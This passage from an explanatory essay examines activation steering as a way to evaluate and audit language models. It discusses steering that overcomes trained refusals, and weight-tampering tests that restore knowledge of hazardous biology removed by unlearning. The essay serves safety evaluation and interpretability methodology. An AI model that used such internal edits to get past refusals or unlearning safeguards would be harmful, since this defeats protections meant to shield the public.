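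The estimated edge would depend on the prompt search, and a better search could move it outwards. The researchers should therefore also control the distance directly, for example by limiting the steering strength at each token so that the state's projection onto the vector never exceeds the largest value that a prompt produced. If steering still beat the best prompt, it would not need to go beyond the prompted range along the vector to do so.

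Limiting the projection would not rule out unusual combinations such as (1, 0) in the refusal example. The researchers could test for these by replacing each steered state with the nearest state recorded from any prompt. In the example, the nearest states are (0, 0), which loses the harmful request, and (1, 1), which restores the refusal. The hypothesis would be supported for the behaviour being tested if steering lost its advantage after this replacement but kept it when the same procedure shifted states by an equal distance within the region. Adding random vectors of the same length would be another control, since this also moves states out of the region but should not produce the behaviour.

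## What a steered behaviour shows about what users can elicit

Suppose a company has trained a model to write only formal meeting notes and plans to offer it through a website, where customers can type prompts but cannot change the activations. Before the launch, an engineer adds a steering vector and the model writes a casual note. The company wants to know whether a customer could get a casual note by prompting alone.

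Mishra and colleagues object to treating easy steering as evidence that users could get the same behaviour with a prompt, and they write that their theorems rule out this inference. But the theorems concern exact hidden states, and a customer only needs to get a casual note. The theorems also hold for behaviours that prompts bring out easily, so the company cannot use them to determine whether a prompt would bring out this one. A better reason for caution is that a model can resist a prompt-based test and still change under steering.

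Mishra and colleagues propose that benchmarks replace a single score with two figures, one for behaviour under prompts and one for behaviour under internal changes. Which figure matters more depends on what access users have. If the weights are public, anyone can download them and steer the model, so the second figure measures a direct risk. For a model available only through a website, they say that failure under steering "is not evidence of end-user risk". This is a stronger claim than saying that such failure is not proof of risk, and other researchers' work counts against it.

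### Why auditors want internal access

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that outside auditors need more than the ability to send prompts and read answers, even when users will never have more. Auditors can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and their choice of inputs biases the result. A developer who knows the test can also train the model to pass it without fixing the underlying flaw.

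Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. An auditor could compare the model's answers to liberal and conservative users, but this covers only the sampled conversations. If no classifier could tell from the hidden states whether the user was liberal or conservative, that would be stronger evidence that the model does not adapt its answers to the user's politics.

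Casper and colleagues also recommend testing models with direct changes to their hidden states. We can write the reasoning as an inequality. Let $P$ be the set of changes to the hidden states that prompts can cause, $M$ a larger set that contains $P$, and $R(\delta)$ the rate of unwanted behaviour under a change $\delta$. Then

$$\max_{\delta\in P} R(\delta) \;\le\; \max_{\delta\in M} R(\delta).$$

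If the model withstands every change in $M$, it also withstands every prompt. If it fails under some change in $M$, a prompt may or may not produce the same failure. Mishra and colleagues criticise the inference that a prompt can produce it, and their criticism leaves the first inference valid.

In practice, no auditor can test all of $M$, and steering with one vector at various strengths covers only a line within it. A prompt may still elicit a behaviour that steering with that vector did not.

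*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends prompt-only tests as the minimum for an informative audit, because their results reflect how the system behaves in practice. Steering results lack this advantage. For example, a company may filter the text that enters and leaves its model, and an engineer who steers the bare model learns nothing about those filters. The two positions are compatible, since prompts can be the minimum without being enough. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to disclose what access they had, which fits with reporting the two figures separately.

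### Predicting the effect of untried inputs

In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested whether changing a model's internals helps predict how it responds to new inputs. They compared 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained to remove hazardous biological knowledge. They ran 11 tests on each version, five that changed only the input and six that changed the model's activations, embeddings or weights, and measured how much each test raised the version's score on questions about the removed knowledge. The training had not used the five input tests, so these stood in for unforeseen inputs.

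Several kinds of internal change correlated with the results of the input tests. In 64 of the 65 versions, the stronger of two kinds of weight change raised the score at least as much as the best input test did. The UK AI Security Institute supplied a private input test, which most of the team could not see. The weight changes raised the score at least as much as this test did in 60 versions, but the correlations with its results were weaker.

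Che and colleagues then used other tests to predict each version's worst result on the input tests. When they used four predictors, the accuracy of the prediction (*r*) was 0.83 if internal changes were among them and 0.77 if not. Internal changes did not consistently improve predictions of the average result.

The figure of 64 out of 65 shows that the estimate is cautious, but not that it is close, because a test that always predicted complete failure would be just as cautious. In the version that best balanced removing the knowledge with keeping other abilities, the strongest input test raised accuracy from 26 to 28 per cent, while the strongest internal change raised it to 66 per cent, near the original model's 70.

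All 65 versions came from one base model, and most were successive snapshots from the same few training runs, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. Results on one set of biology questions also predicted results on another poorly. In a separate experiment on nine models, most of them trained to refuse harmful requests, Che and colleagues found no clear correlation between the results of internal changes and those of input tests, though nine models are too few to rule one out. None of the tests added a difference-of-means vector, so the study supports internal testing in general but does not show how well ordinary steering predicts the effect of prompts.

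### How steering can be informative without being proof

Steering can help predict what prompts will do, even though success with one does not imply success with the other. Suppose testers examine 100 similar models and get the following invented results.

| | A prompt works | No prompt found | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering works | 56 | 14 | 70 |
| Steering fails | 3 | 27 | 30 |

The 14 models in the first row show that successful steering does not guarantee a working prompt. But successful steering does raise the chance that a prompt works from 59 to 80 per cent, and failed steering lowers it to 10 per cent. This could be because both methods work better when training has only weakly suppressed a behaviour. Che and colleagues found that three underlying patterns accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in their test results, and they take this to mean that different tests exploit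 related mechanisms.

If steering worked on all 100 models, the testers would learn nothing about prompts from its success, and the chance would stay at 59 per cent. This is a concern for refusals, because steering overcame most of them in every model that Mishra and colleagues tested. Knowing only that steering worked would therefore not distinguish one model from another. The lowest steering strength that works might be more informative, but researchers would first have to check that it correlates with the results of prompts.

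### Steering as evidence about mechanisms

Researchers also use steering to study how models work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes steering as a causality test for probes, which are classifiers that predict a property such as formality from hidden states. An accurate probe shows that the states contain information about formality. If steering along the probe's direction makes the text more formal, that direction can affect the output.

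This still leaves two explanations. The model may use the same direction to control formality in ordinary text, or the vector may have created an unusual state that happens to produce formal text. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction for refusals. If changing a hidden state makes a model refuse, researchers can conclude that the change affects refusals under the conditions they tested, but not that they have found the model's refusal mechanism or that the result will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

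*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows how an edit can create an effect that the model does not normally produce. Suppose hidden states have two coordinates. The first is 1 for formal prompts and −1 for casual ones, but no later layer uses it. Changing the second would change the output, but it is 0 for every prompt.

A researcher edits the casual state along the diagonal between the two coordinates, giving it the formal state's value in that direction, which results in (0, 1). The output changes because the second coordinate is no longer 0, even though the model never uses this coordinate on real text.

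Swapping the whole state exposes the problem, because replacing (−1, 0) with (1, 0) changes only the unused coordinate and leaves the output unchanged. Limiting the size of the edit would not expose it, since the misleading edit has a length of 1.4, less than the natural difference of 2 between the two states. A difference of means would avoid this particular error, because it would be (2, 0) and have no effect.

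Makelov and colleagues found a direction of this kind in a real model, on a task of choosing between two names. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports that editing this direction reduced the gap between the names' output scores by 46.7 per cent, while swapping the whole state of the same feedforward network increased it by 8 per cent. This comparison is not decisive, because a direction that Makelov and colleagues had validated in other ways also had a larger effect than a whole-state swap. They argue that edits to the residual stream, where most steering takes place, are less prone to the illusion.

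Difference-of-means vectors can mislead in another way. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) works through an example network with three hidden units. If we call its two classes formal and casual, a total above zero means formal.

| Hidden state | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First formal text | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
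| Second formal text | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either casual text | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First casual text, steered | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second casual text, steered | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering succeeds on both casual texts, but it activates unit 3 on the first and unit 1 on the second. Formal text also activates unit 1, whereas none of the original texts activates unit 3. Reporting only a success rate of 100 per cent would hide this difference.

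Grant and colleagues report that the effect disappears when they move the steered state to the nearest weighted average of the two formal states. They conclude that leaving the natural region caused the effect. However, that average lies exactly halfway between the two formal states and itself has a total of 0, so the effect may disappear because the replacement is a poor example of a formal state.

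They also extend the network with a third class and a value that depends on context. When steered, the first casual text switches to the third class once this value passes 0.75, while no unsteered text switches below 1.25. A vector that looks harmless in one context can therefore cause an unexpected change in another, so they advise researchers to test in several contexts and report how far the states have moved from natural ones.

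### Which controls help

Comparing the steering vector with random vectors of the same length tests whether its direction matters or whether any vector of that length would have the same effect. If the steering vector were itself random, it would have a 1 in 100 chance of having a larger effect than 99 other random vectors. This test is fairly easy to pass, because in a space with thousands of dimensions most random directions have little to do with any given behaviour. A harder comparison would use the difference in activations between two random groups of natural prompts, scaled to the same length. Neither comparison rules out an unnatural route, since the steering vector's particular direction may be what activates it.

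Keeping the strength within the natural range removes one source of unusual states. *The Geometry of Representational Failures in Vision Language Models* (2026) does this by letting each token set its own strength. To replace concept *A* with concept *B*, it changes the state *h* to

$$h' = h - (h\cdot \hat v_A)\,\hat v_A + (h\cdot \hat v_A)\,\hat v_B,$$

where $\hat v_A$ and $\hat v_B$ are the concepts' vectors, scaled to length 1. A state with a projection of 3 on *A* loses that amount and gains a push of 3 towards *B*, while a state with a projection of 0 does not change. The edited state may still combine values that never occur together. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) addresses this by comparing ordinary steering with steering that stays on a surface representing natural activations.

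Swapping activations between natural prompts also helps. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that steering can change activations that have the same value for every input. Swapping these activations between inputs never changes the output, so an effect that appears only under steering does not explain how the model distinguishes one input from another.

Researchers can also test a prompt alongside the controls to see what steering adds to an ordinary instruction. *Does Physics Live in the Activations?* (2026) steers video models to change which way a ball rolls. It uses only random starting points from which the unsteered ball rolls left, and counts how often steering sends it right. In every model tested, the steering vector worked more often than both a control and a text prompt.

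### What a careful report should state

A careful report of a steering result should give readers enough detail to judge both what users could elicit and what the result reveals about the model:

- The layer, token positions and strength, the texts that supplied the vector, and whether the test requests were new.
- The rate of the behaviour without intervention, under steering and under the best prompt, as separate figures, along with how many prompts the researchers tried and how they searched.
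- Who could make the internal change in practice, and whether the tests included the filters that real users face.
- How far the steered states lie from natural ones, by a stated measure, and how the effect varies with strength and context.
- The results for random vectors and whole-state swaps, and any loss of relevance or fluency.

To use invented numbers, the engineer might report that steering the company's model raised the share of casual notes from 1 to 70 per cent on 200 new requests, while the best of 2,000 prompts reached 6 per cent. Steering with random vectors of the same length never raised the share above 2 per cent, and the steered states stayed within the natural range along the vector. The company could conclude that training had not removed the model's ability to write casual notes and that customers could already get some by prompting, but not that a customer would reach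 70 per cent or that the model uses this direction to choose a style when nobody is steering it.
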